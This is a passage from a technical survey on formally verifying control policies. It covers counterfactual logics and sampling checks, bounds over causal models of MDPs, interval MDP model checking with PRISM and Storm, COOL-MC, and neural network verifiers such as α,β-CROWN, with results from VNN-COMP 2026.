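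The translation assumes that no hidden variable influences both the action and the next state, and it treats the MDP's transition probabilities as the effects of interventions. If engineers take the 0.37% for coasting from the confounded logs, the model will satisfy the formula I@0.P≤0.01(F collided), where I means "always coast", because writing the requirement as an intervention does not remove the confounding from the model's probabilities.

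### Checking by sampling

Kazemi and colleagues check PCFTL formulas by statistical model checking. A program simulates paths of the counterfactual model and tests whether enough of them satisfy φ. It uses Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which decides after each batch of evidence whether to stop or continue. For a threshold of 0.9 and a margin of 0.02, the test compares two hypotheses, that the true probability is at least 0.92 or that it is at most 0.88. After m paths, of which d satisfy φ, it computes

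ratio = (0.88^d × 0.12^(m−d)) / (0.92^d × 0.08^(m−d))

Each success multiplies the ratio by about 0.96 and each failure multiplies it by 1.5. With the error limits used in the experiments, the test rejects the requirement when the ratio reaches 16 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 0.21. Seven failures in a row are enough to reject the requirement, and 36 successes in a row are enough to accept it.

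These limits allow a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a requirement and a 20% chance of wrongly accepting one. For a safety case, the limit on wrong acceptance should be the stricter of the two. Tighter limits would need more samples, but no finite sample would make the method sound. The implementation also handles only formulas that have a time limit and no nested counterfactual operators.

In the first experiment, an agent on a 4×4 grid has to reach a goal within ten steps and avoid an unsafe region. With probability 0.1, the environment moves it somewhere it did not intend to go. Kazemi and colleagues recorded paths under a deliberately poor policy and computed how an optimal policy would have done under the same random factors. They repeated this 1,000 times with 100 paths each. The optimal policy would have succeeded noticeably more often than the poor one, but its success rate would have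 been somewhat lower if it had taken over one step later.

The second experiment used four tasks on 6×6 grids from MiniGrid, a collection of simulated grid worlds. In one task, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. For each task, Kazemi and colleagues trained one neural network policy for ten million steps and another for 200. The requirement was to complete the task within 50 steps with probability at least 0.9.

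| Formula | Verdict in all four tasks | Simulated paths needed |
|---|---|---|
| The well-trained policy meets the requirement | True | 75 to 125 |
| The undertrained policy would have met it in the recorded cases | False | 25 to 50 |
| The undertrained policy would have been the better one | False | 50 to 100 |

The verdicts were the same whether the undertrained policy took over at the start or ten steps later. The experiment shows that the procedure works with neural network policies and needs few samples. It is a weak test of the counterfactual part, because an ordinary comparison would probably have given the same verdicts for policies this different.

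### Many causal models for one MDP

The Gumbel-max SCM is only one of many SCMs that reproduce a given MDP, and these SCMs can imply different counterfactuals. Suppose the braking car's log does record whether there was a queue and shows a collision on a clear road while the car was coasting. On a clear road, 0.1% of encounters end in a collision whichever action the car takes.

In one SCM, the same random event causes a collision whether the car coasts or brakes. Another driver swerves into it once in a thousand encounters, so braking early would have made no difference. In a second SCM, a coasting car hits debris once in a thousand encounters, and a braking car is hit by a tailgater in a different one in a thousand. If a coasting car hit debris, braking early would have prevented the collision. The two SCMs have the same graph and the same transition probabilities. An experiment on these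 variables cannot distinguish them, because no car can both coast and brake in the same encounter. Engineers would have to record another variable, such as whether debris was present.

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) computes the lowest and highest counterfactual probability over all SCMs that fit the MDP. It builds on a method by Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim in which each value of the random factor stands for a table that lists the next state for every combination of state and action. An SCM is then a probability distribution over these tables, and it fits the MDP if it reproduces the transition probabilities. Finding the extremes is a linear optimisation problem with one variable per table, and an MDP with ten states and four actions has 10^40 tables.

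Lally and colleagues prove that for MDPs the problem has an exact solution in a short formula. Let q be the probability of the recorded transition, and p the ordinary probability of the outcome in question under the alternative action. The tables that produce both have a total probability of at most the smaller of p and q, and at least p + q − 1. Dividing by q, because the recorded transition did happen, gives

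max(0, (p + q − 1)/q) ≤ counterfactual probability ≤ min(1, p/q)

For the collision on the clear road, p and q are both 0.001, so the bounds are 0 and 1 and the question can't be answered. If there was a queue, q is 0.10 and p is 0.005, so the bounds are 0 and 0.05. The probability that braking early would have prevented the collision is then at least 95%, whichever SCM is correct. Some counterfactual requirements can therefore be settled without choosing an SCM, provided the transition probabilities differ enough between the actions.

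### What the extra assumptions cost

Bounds of 0 and 1 on a probability give no information, and the uncertainty from even moderately wide bounds accumulates over several time steps. Lally and colleagues therefore add two assumptions, counterfactual stability and counterfactual monotonicity. Under monotonicity, the counterfactual probability of an outcome that occurred must be at least its ordinary probability in the counterfactual case, and that of an outcome that was possible but did not occur must be at most its ordinary probability there.

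A toy MDP with three states and a single action illustrates the effect. From state 0, the system moves to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and in the recorded case it moved to state 1. The counterfactual question is where it would have moved if it had started in state 1.

| | To state 0 | To state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transition probability | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| All compatible SCMs | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
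| Gumbel-max SCM | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| All compatible SCMs with stability | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| All compatible SCMs with stability and monotonicity | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Stability alone has no effect here, but monotonicity fixes the probabilities of states 0 and 2 at 0.4 and 0.6. Both states were possible in the recorded case and neither occurred, so their probabilities cannot rise above these values, and since they must add up to 1, they cannot fall either. Lally and colleagues argue that this is the sensible answer, since the record contains no reason to favour either state, and that the Gumbel-max SCM shifts the probabilities without good reason.

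Whether a policy meets a counterfactual requirement depends on assumptions that the MDP cannot support. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) describes a counterfactual model as a graphical or interventional model with added assumptions about how outcomes in different hypothetical worlds are related. Data on what happens under each action do not test those added assumptions.

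For the collision on the clear road, the stability assumption alone determines whether braking early would have prevented it. Early braking leaves the odds of a collision unchanged, so the assumption implies that the car would have collided anyway. It excludes the SCM with the debris and the tailgater, even though that SCM fits the data perfectly. Investigators who relied on stability would clear the coasting policy of blame without any evidence. The assumption is doubtful whenever two actions can fail for different reasons, as coasting and braking do.

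Lally and colleagues let users drop either assumption if an expert considers it implausible. In their five test environments, dropping the assumptions often makes little difference on average. In a model of sepsis treatment, the mean width of the bounds is 0.138 with both assumptions and 0.140 with neither. In a grid world where moves often go wrong, it is 0.552 with both and 0.646 with neither. They conclude that the assumptions do not exclude too many SCMs, but an average is weak evidence about the effect of the assumptions in a particular accident.

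They also use the bounds to find policies that would have done as well as possible under the least favourable compatible SCM. On 100 recorded paths per environment, these policies had better worst-case rewards than policies computed from the Gumbel-max SCM, for example 1,660 against −85 for sepsis. This is expected, because only the former were optimised for the worst case. For one disastrous sepsis path, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average. The new method was also 4 to 251 times faster than the older one, because it uses a formula instead of drawing samples.

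### When the probabilities are estimates

These bounds require exact transition probabilities, which engineers rarely have. In a follow-up paper, Lally and colleagues extended the method to interval MDPs, in which each transition probability is known only to lie within an interval. They estimate the intervals from recorded paths and compute counterfactual bounds that hold for every MDP within the intervals and every SCM that fits it, under the same two assumptions. If the intervals contain the true MDP with 90% confidence, the counterfactual bounds are valid with at least 90% confidence. The upper bounds are exact. Some lower bounds are slightly lower than necessary, which keeps the calculation fast and does not affect their validity.

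A grid-world test shows how much of the uncertainty comes from each source. Lally and colleagues recorded paths under a poor policy and bounded the reward that a better policy would have earned. The better policy's true average reward was 333.

| Paths used to estimate the MDP | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
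| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 |

More data bring the bounds closer to 249 and 387, but no number of recorded paths will close the gap between them, because many SCMs fit the same MDP.

Lally and colleagues then look for the smallest number of action changes that would have guaranteed a better result in a recorded case. In one example, an agent in a grid world walked into a fire. Changing one action would have kept it out of the fire on most counterfactual paths, but it would not have reached the goal. Changing two actions would have taken it to the goal on more than 60% of the paths. Calculations based on the Gumbel-max SCM often underestimate the number of changes needed, so interventions chosen this way might not have worked. Lally and colleagues leave hidden confounders to future work.

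### Finding the cause of one violation

Investigators of a failure often want to know which decision caused it. Halpern and Pearl's theory of actual causality defines causation for particular events, not for general claims such as "smoking causes cancer". Roughly, a decision is an actual cause of a failure if both occurred, the failure would not have occurred under a different decision (possibly with some other variables held fixed), and the decision was sufficient for the failure in the circumstances. The cause must also be minimal, with no superfluous parts.

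*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2024) turns this definition into a problem for an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints has a solution. The solver searches a collection of recorded runs for one with both the suspected cause and the failure, and another with neither. It also checks that every run resembling the first in the relevant variables ends in failure.

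One test case is Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley within 100 time steps. In one run, the neural network controller accelerated right, towards the goal at position 0.6, and the car got no further than about 0.12. In another run from the same starting point, a controller first accelerated left, and the car gained momentum from the opposite slope and reached the goal. The analysis identifies the first acceleration to the right as the cause of the failure.

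In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land on a pad. Two runs reached the same position to the left of the pad. One controller fired the left engine, which pushed the craft to the right, and it landed safely. The other fired the main engine and missed the pad, so the analysis identifies firing the main engine as the cause of the failure.

Comparing all runs takes a long time, so Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour developed a shortcut. They look for the first two runs in a small subset, which they enlarge if necessary, and check the third condition on a simplified model that merges similar states. For Lunar Lander, the shortcut handled 80,000 runs in under 250 seconds, while the solver alone exceeded the 1,200-second limit at 20,000 runs. The fastest version searched the recorded runs with ordinary data-analysis software instead of the solver.

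The causes it finds are less certain than the word "actual" suggests. The runs came from many different networks, 47 for Mountain Car and more than 570 for Lunar Lander, so two runs that differ in their first action may also differ in later ones. In Mountain Car, the successful controller accelerated left at both of the first two steps, while the failing one accelerated right at both. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the first action, whereas the robot calculation isolates the effect of a policy change by keeping the disturbances fixed.

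Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour also leave out the minimality condition, and their search may run forever without finding a cause. They name systems with probabilities as a natural next step, and *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) addresses these. For now, a cause holds only relative to the runs supplied. It may stop counting as one when someone adds a run in which the same decision led to success in the same circumstances.

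## Model checking the policy in a finite causal model

Probabilistic model checking computes the probability that a finite-state system violates a requirement. It uses the system's transition probabilities, whereas the statistical check for PCFTL formulas estimates the answer from simulated paths. The calculation therefore adds no sampling error, but the transition probabilities still depend on the causal graph.

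### From equations to a Markov chain

Engineers who start from an SCM first divide each continuous variable into bins. A state is then a combination of bins, such as "20 to 25 metres from the junction, at 10 to 12 metres per second". For every state s and action a, they compute the probability of each next state s′ when a controller takes that action. If f is the equation for the next state and u stands for the random factors,

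P(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σ P(u), summed over every u for which f(s, a, u) = s′

If they have data but no equations, they use an identification formula such as back-door adjustment.

Fixing the policy π turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which has states and transition probabilities but no choices. Let xₙ(s) be the probability that the chain reaches an unsafe state within n steps of s. It is always 1 if s is itself unsafe. For every other state, x₀(s) is 0 and

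xₙ(s) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, do(π(s))) · xₙ₋₁(s′)

In value iteration, a program computes x₁ for all states, uses the results to compute x₂, and so on. If the requirement has no time limit, the program repeats the step until the values settle. They approach the true probability from below, so stopping too early understates the risk. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) lists several variants that address problems of accuracy and convergence.

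Suppose the requirement for the braking car is at most a 5% chance of a collision in ten independent encounters. Engineers whose graph omits the queue enter 0.37% as the collision probability for coasting. The recursion becomes

xₙ = 0.0037 + 0.9963 · xₙ₋₁

which gives 0.37% after one encounter, 0.74% after two and 3.6% after ten. "Always coast" passes.

PRISM and Storm are two well-known programs that automate the calculation. The user describes the model in PRISM's language, which Storm also reads. For the coasting car, with n as the number of encounters so far, one command is enough:

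`[coast] n<10 & !collided -> 0.0037:(collided'=true) + 0.9963:(n'=n+1);`

The condition before the arrow determines when the command applies, and the part after the arrow lists each probability followed by its outcome. The requirement is `P<=0.05 [F collided]`. The program generates the reachable states, runs the recursion and reports whether the probability of a collision is at most 0.05.

If the engineers leave the policy unspecified, the program can compute the risk under the safest possible policy by choosing the lowest-risk action at each step. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses such risk values to build shields, which block actions that are too risky.

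### Allowing for sampling error

The 0.37% figure is an estimate from 74,000 cases of coasting. An interval MDP replaces each transition probability with a lower and an upper bound, and a proof has to hold for every MDP within those bounds.

Engineers often obtain the bounds with the Clopper–Pearson method. If an outcome occurred x times in n trials, and the permitted chance of error is δ, the interval is

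[B(δ/2; x, n − x + 1), B(1 − δ/2; x + 1, n − x)]

where B(q; a, b) is the value below which a Beta(a, b) distribution has a share q of its probability. The lower end is the probability at which x or more occurrences would be only just plausible, and the upper end is the probability at which x or fewer would be.

A model with many estimated probabilities needs wider intervals, because each estimate adds another chance of error. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) divides the total permitted error equally among the unknown probabilities. For 95% confidence that 50 intervals all contain the true probabilities, each interval needs 99.9% confidence. At that level, the interval for the coasting car runs from about 0.30% to 0.45%, compared with 0.32% to 0.41% at 95%.

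Worst-case value iteration uses the same recursion, but with the permitted probabilities that maximize the risk at each step. The coasting car has only two outcomes per encounter, so the worst case is a collision probability of 0.45% every time. Over ten encounters this gives 1 − 0.9955¹⁰ = 4.4%, and the policy still passes.

With more outcomes, the probabilities must also add up to 1. Suilen and colleagues describe a simple method that finds the worst case exactly. The program gives every outcome its lower bound, then hands out the remaining probability to the worst outcomes first, up to their upper bounds. In this made-up example, the lower bounds add up to 0.7, which leaves 0.3 to distribute:

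| Next state | Risk from there | Permitted interval | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collided | 1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Skidding | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Under control | 0.01 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 |

The worst-case risk is 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.364.

This method treats the intervals for different states and actions as unrelated. If one unknown quantity, such as tyre wear, affects many states, the result remains valid but may be too pessimistic. Suilen and colleagues note that accounting for such links generally makes evaluating a policy NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases.

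Rare events are also difficult to handle because an outcome that never occurred in the data gets a lower probability bound of zero, so it may or may not be possible. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends interval MDP checking to all LTL requirements, but shows that intervals containing zero turn the problem into a kind of game against the environment and require a special type of automaton.

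### What the intervals cover

Schnitzer and colleagues prove that, with the chosen confidence, a policy performs at least as well in the true system as in the worst-case calculation. Using intervals also has practical benefits over single estimates. In experiments in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), shields based on single estimates sometimes allowed violations of the safety requirement.

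However, the intervals allow only for chance error in the counts. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) explicitly requires the random disturbances in the data to be independent of the recorded states and actions. The drivers in the braking example violate this condition because they react to the queue, which is part of the random disturbance in a model that omits it. The true 2.08% therefore lies outside the wider interval too. Logs from a controller that saw only the recorded state would satisfy the condition, because it could not react to anything else.

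A change of environment can also invalidate the intervals. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues studied a version of the Mountain Car task in which a neural network estimates the car's position from images. They counted how often the network made errors of each size in each part of the track, turned the counts into intervals, and checked the interval MDP. This guarantees, with a given confidence in the data, that the car meets the requirement with at least a given probability.

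For a new environment, the method uses new data to compute, for each state, the probability that the new error rates still lie within the old intervals. The overall score is the median of these probabilities, because states with little data would otherwise dominate it. The score distinguished familiar from changed conditions in the paper's tests, but it can be high even if the network fails in a few states, and those may be the dangerous ones. The paper's theorem for new environments covers a more cautious version of the method, which uses the lowest probability instead of the median.

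### Querying a neural policy state by state

A neural network policy is inconvenient to write by hand in PRISM's language. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that avoids this problem by running the network while building the Markov chain. Starting from the initial state, the tool feeds each state it reaches to the network and records the action. It looks up the possible next states for that action in the MDP and adds them to the chain with their probabilities. When no new states remain, it passes the chain to Storm.

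The tool needs only the network's output for each state, so the network's size and architecture do not matter. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) extends the approach to policies that choose actions at random, but it still requires a memoryless policy and finitely many states and actions.

The chain contains only states that the policy can reach, which may be a small part of the MDP. In a taxi task, Gross and colleagues reduced 8,576 states to 252 and proved that the taxi never runs out of fuel under the trained policy. In a task with moving obstacles on a 10×10 grid, the full MDP had 119 million transitions and did not fit in their laptop's memory. The chain had 29 million, and Storm could check it. On a 12×12 grid, checking the chain also failed.

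*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies COOL-MC to a model of intensive care based on about 17,000 patient records. The model has 717 states, almost all of them clusters of similar patient conditions, and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Gross used Storm to calculate that the survival probability under any policy lies between 0.633 and 0.8751. A neural policy that was first trained to copy an optimal policy, and then trained further, reached the upper limit.

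Gross then tested which inputs the network relied on. In 93.4% of states, the most important input was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours, rather than any sign of the patient's condition. De Haan and colleagues found a similar reliance on the expert's previous action in their networks. The survival probability could not reveal this problem because it covers only the patient states in the model, and in those states no other actions were better than the policy's.

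Gross warns that the clusters lose clinical detail and that the records reflect practice from 2001 to 2012. If doctors chose the recorded treatments in response to signs that the model omits, its transition probabilities are also confounded, like the 0.37% for coasting. The figure of 0.8751 is exact for the model, but the benchmark's creators say that nobody should use the benchmark to guide medical practice.

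In a later paper also titled *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) checked a policy for maintaining three bridges with a shared budget. The policy had a 3.5% probability of violating the safety requirement over 20 years, although the theoretical minimum was zero. It also focused far more on the first bridge than on the other two. Gross invented the bridges' deterioration rates, so the experiment shows that the method can find a flaw in a policy but is not evidence about real bridges.

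### State-space growth and binning

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten variables with ten bins each give ten billion states, and a flat transition table needs an entry for every pair of states under every action. Coarser bins give fewer states, but they merge situations that may differ in risk.

One remedy is to make the bins small enough to keep the error below a known bound. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes* (2015) calculates that, for a system with four continuous variables over ten time steps, a standard uniform grid needs about 290,000 bins per variable to keep the error in the safety probability below 0.2. Even that grid would be useless for the braking car, because an error of 20 percentage points is four times the 5% limit.

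Binning can also create confounding that was not in the original data. Suppose the logs record the exact distance to a queue, but the engineers merge all distances under 100 metres into one bin. Drivers brake more often for the nearer queues in the bin, so the logged cases of coasting mostly involve the farther ones. The collision rate in those cases therefore understates the risk for a controller that coasts toward every queue in the bin.

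Nazeri and colleagues avoid both problems by including the differences within a bin in the probability intervals. They assume a known limit on how much a change in the starting state can change the next state. Suppose that, with the same random disturbance, a car starting anywhere else in the bin would have ended at most 0.3 metres from where the recorded car did. If the recorded car ended at 12.5 metres, every car from its starting bin would have ended between 12.2 and 12.8 metres, so the case counts as a certain arrival in the bin from 12 to 13 metres. If it ended at 12.9 metres, the range is 12.6 to 13.2 metres, and the case counts only as a possible arrival in each of two bins. The certain arrivals determine the lower bound on the transition probability, and the possible arrivals determine the upper bound.

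The resulting bounds hold for every starting point in the bin, so it does not matter which ones the drivers favoured when they chose to coast. But the limit on the car's sensitivity is an assumption about its mechanism, and if the limit is too small, the bounds may be wrong.

Peper and colleagues find the possible next states by evaluating the controller and the equations of motion at the corners of each bin. A neural network controller might output a different action in the middle of a bin, which this check would miss.

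### Variables the policy cannot observe

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP in which the controller receives only limited information about the state. According to Suilen and colleagues, finding an optimal policy for a POMDP with no time limit is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. Checking a given policy that has no memory is much easier. The engineers include the hidden variable in the state but not in the policy's input, and then build the chain as before. For the braking car, "queue ahead" and "no queue" would be separate states in which the policy receives the same input. If the policy has memory, the contents of that memory must also be part of the state, which makes the model larger.

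This approach works only if someone knows about the hidden variable and can estimate its probabilities. Bridge inspectors, for example, can differ by several points on a ten-point scale when they rate the same component, and some corrosion is invisible to them. Gross nevertheless assumed that the ratings were correct, because the data on inspection errors that a POMDP would have required are rarely available.

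### Factoring the model along the causal graph

A sparse causal graph reduces the number of probabilities that engineers have to estimate and store, because the transition model can be a product with one factor per variable, as in Cai and colleagues' world model. Suppose there are n variables with k bins each, and the engineers store a lower and an upper bound for every probability. For a single action, they need:

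| Transition model | Bounds to store | With n = 4 and k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One table for the whole state | 2k²ⁿ | 200,000,000 |
| One table per variable, each depending on all four variables | 2nkⁿ⁺¹ | 800,000 |
| One table per variable, each with two direct causes | 2nk³ | 8,000 |

Nazeri and colleagues use the second kind of model and leave sparser graphs to future work. On five simulated systems, including a pendulum and a planar robot, their method needed up to 23 times less memory than a method with a single table. The success probability they could guarantee rose by up to 25 percentage points.

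The guarantees improve because each factor can use more of the data. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of a computer network in which a machine's risk of failure depends only on its own state and its neighbours' states. Every observation of the machine with the same combination of these states counts towards the same estimate, whatever the rest of the network is doing. There are also fewer intervals, so each one can be narrower. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, their best method needed 60,000 recorded paths to match the guarantee that a single table gave after a million paths.

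PRISM combines the factors by multiplying their lower bounds together and their upper bounds together. This is fast and sound, but it admits combinations of probabilities that the separate factors could never produce. In the same aircraft task, this method took 6 seconds but guaranteed a value of only 0.65. An exact calculation took 42 minutes and guaranteed 0.73. Schnitzer and colleagues obtained 0.73 in 44 seconds by adding constraints that exclude most of the impossible combinations.

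Factoring makes the transition tables smaller but leaves the number of states unchanged. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2013) warns that the state values need not have a simple structure even if the transitions do. In the four-variable system from 2015, where each variable depends on itself and at most one other, factoring reduces the number of stored entries from 4.8 × 10⁴³ to 1.8 × 10¹², but the safety calculation would still take 3.5 × 10²¹ operations.

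The product of the variables' separate probabilities is correct only if no hidden common cause links the variables at the next step. Suppose a car and the one behind it each have a 1% chance of failing to stop. If the failures are independent, both cars fail in 0.01% of cases. If ice on the road causes every failure, both fail in 1% of cases, a hundred times as often. Intervals around the two separate probabilities would not reveal the error, because both probabilities are correct.

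## Verifying the neural networks inside the controller

COOL-MC runs a neural policy on every state in a finite list, so it does not check distances and speeds that fall between the listed values. To cover a whole range of inputs, a verifier has to analyse the arithmetic inside the network. The same methods apply to networks that serve as mechanisms in the causal model and to networks that interpret camera images, although images raise a separate problem.

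### Two phases per unit

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum z through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU unit has two phases. If z is zero or more, the unit is active and passes z on unchanged. If z is negative, the unit is inactive and outputs 0.

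If the phase of every unit were known, the network would reduce to a linear formula. Checking whether any permitted input leads to an unsafe output would then be a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. But the phases depend on the input, and n units allow up to 2^n combinations of phases. A network with 300 units, which is small by current standards, allows up to about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

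Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and that a method for finding solutions quickly in every case would also solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows such a method. Their argument uses 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about formulas such as

(a or not b or c) and (not a or c or d) and …

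The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every bracket true. To turn the formula into a network, let each variable be an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The first bracket becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

which is 1 if the bracket is true and 0 if it is false. The network adds up the brackets, so with k brackets its output is k only if all of them are true. The inputs are real numbers, however, and something has to exclude values such as 0.5. For this, the network computes ReLU(ε − a) + ReLU(a + ε − 1) for each variable, where ε is a small positive number. The sum equals ε only if a is exactly 0 or 1. A program that could always tell quickly whether a network can produce a given output could therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

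*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original 2017 proof. The 2017 construction allowed some inputs that did not correspond to any assignment of true and false. The other half of the proof, meant to show that solutions are quick to check, relied on guessing an unsafe input but did not establish that a reasonably short one exists. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLU units are active and solve the remaining linear program. They also show that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and constants take only three different values. Simplifying the architecture therefore does not avoid this hardness unless the number of ReLU units stays small.

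### Bounding the output

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. In practice, verifiers often avoid most of the 2^n combinations by computing bounds on the output instead of the exact output.

Take a made-up network with two ReLU units that sets the braking car's deceleration when there is a queue ahead. Its input x is the difference between the car's speed and a reference speed, in units of 5 metres per second, and ranges from −2 to 2. Its output, in metres per second squared, is

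b(x) = 1 + 4·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1)

The deceleration b is 1 up to the reference speed, rises to 5 at one unit above it, and then stays at 5. b must always be positive so that the car never speeds up toward a queue. A person can see that this holds here, but a verifier has to check a network with thousands of units using only its weights.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each unit, layer by layer. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. The input to the second unit lies between −3 and 1, so ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The lower bound on the output is then 1 + 4·0 − 4·1 = −3, and the proof fails. This bound combines ReLU(x) = 0, which requires x to be at most 0, with ReLU(x − 1) = 1, which requires x to be 2. No input satisfies both conditions, but the method includes this combination because it does not track that the two units share an input.

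Linear relaxation keeps that information by enclosing each unit between two straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU unit lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how the verifier α,β-CROWN uses these lines. It starts at the output and works back to the input. For a lower bound on the output, it replaces each unit that has a positive coefficient by its lower line, and each unit that has a negative coefficient by its upper line. In the example, ReLU(x) is at least αx and ReLU(x − 1) is at most (x + 2)/4, so

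b(x) ≥ 1 + 4αx − (x + 2) = (4α − 1)x − 1

With α = 0, the lowest value of this line is −3, no better than before. With α = 1/4, x cancels out and the bound is −1. α,β-CROWN searches for good values of α automatically, but here even the best value does not prove the requirement.

The remedy is branch-and-bound: split the range of inputs and bound each part separately. Suppose the verifier splits at x = 0. For x between −2 and 0, both units are inactive and b is exactly 1. For x between 0 and 2, the first unit is always active, so ReLU(x) is simply x. The input to the second unit now lies between −1 and 1, which lowers its upper line to x/2. Therefore

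b(x) ≥ 1 + 4x − 2x = 1 + 2x ≥ 1

Both parts are safe, and the proof is complete.

| Method | Proved lower bound on the deceleration |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −3 |
| Linear relaxation with the best α | −1 |
| Linear relaxation after one split | 1 |
| True minimum | 1 |

α,β-CROWN runs these steps in order of cost. It first looks for a counterexample by following the slope of the output downhill from many starting points. If it finds none, it bounds the whole input range once, and if the bound is inconclusive, it starts splitting. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at the same time. Li and colleagues describe two rules for choosing which input to split. One takes the input with the widest range, and the other takes the input whose range, multiplied by its coefficient in the linear bound, is largest. Some verifiers also split on the phase of a ReLU unit, which suits images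 better, because halving the range of one pixel among thousands changes very little.

If time runs out, the verifier returns "unknown". Loose bounds can stop it from finding a proof, but they don't make its proofs invalid. The method works for any formula built from supported operations, so engineers can connect a policy network to a learned mechanism for the car's motion and bound the car's next state. Verifying behaviour over many steps requires further methods.

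### What current tools can prove

Developers of these tools compete every year in VNN-COMP, where the organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports the results for thirteen tools (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026). Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing if it reaches no conclusion, and loses 150 points for an incorrect result. On each benchmark, the best tool scores 100 and the others score in proportion to their points. The main track had 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

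| Tool | Score | Tasks solved (of 3,373) | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |

On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 tasks but scored zero because of 86 penalties. α,β-CROWN had also come first the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Vibecheck is new, and its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

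The best-known benchmark is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 ReLU units in six layers, five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. The benchmark has ten properties to verify, four for all 45 networks and six for one network each, which makes 186 tasks. When researchers first attempted them, the tasks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per task, usually in under five seconds. They proved the property in 139 tasks and found a counterexample in the other 47.

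SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how much of this depends on splitting. It searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds, but it never splits. On ACAS Xu, it proved 54 of the 139 true properties and found 38 of the 47 violations.

Image classifiers are harder to verify. The usual property is robustness, meaning that the classification stays the same if every pixel changes by at most a given amount. One developer trained six image classifiers with certified training, a technique that makes networks easier to verify, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out. For the hardest network, 14.33% timed out. That network classified 85.37% of unaltered images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that it would still classify 60.28% correctly after any change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range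 per pixel. Sixty of these checks, chosen to over-represent difficult cases, became a competition benchmark. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them, Vibecheck 33 and PyRAT 16.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change. When the set of allowed inputs is small, most ReLU units are either always active or always inactive across that set, so the verifier has few cases to check.

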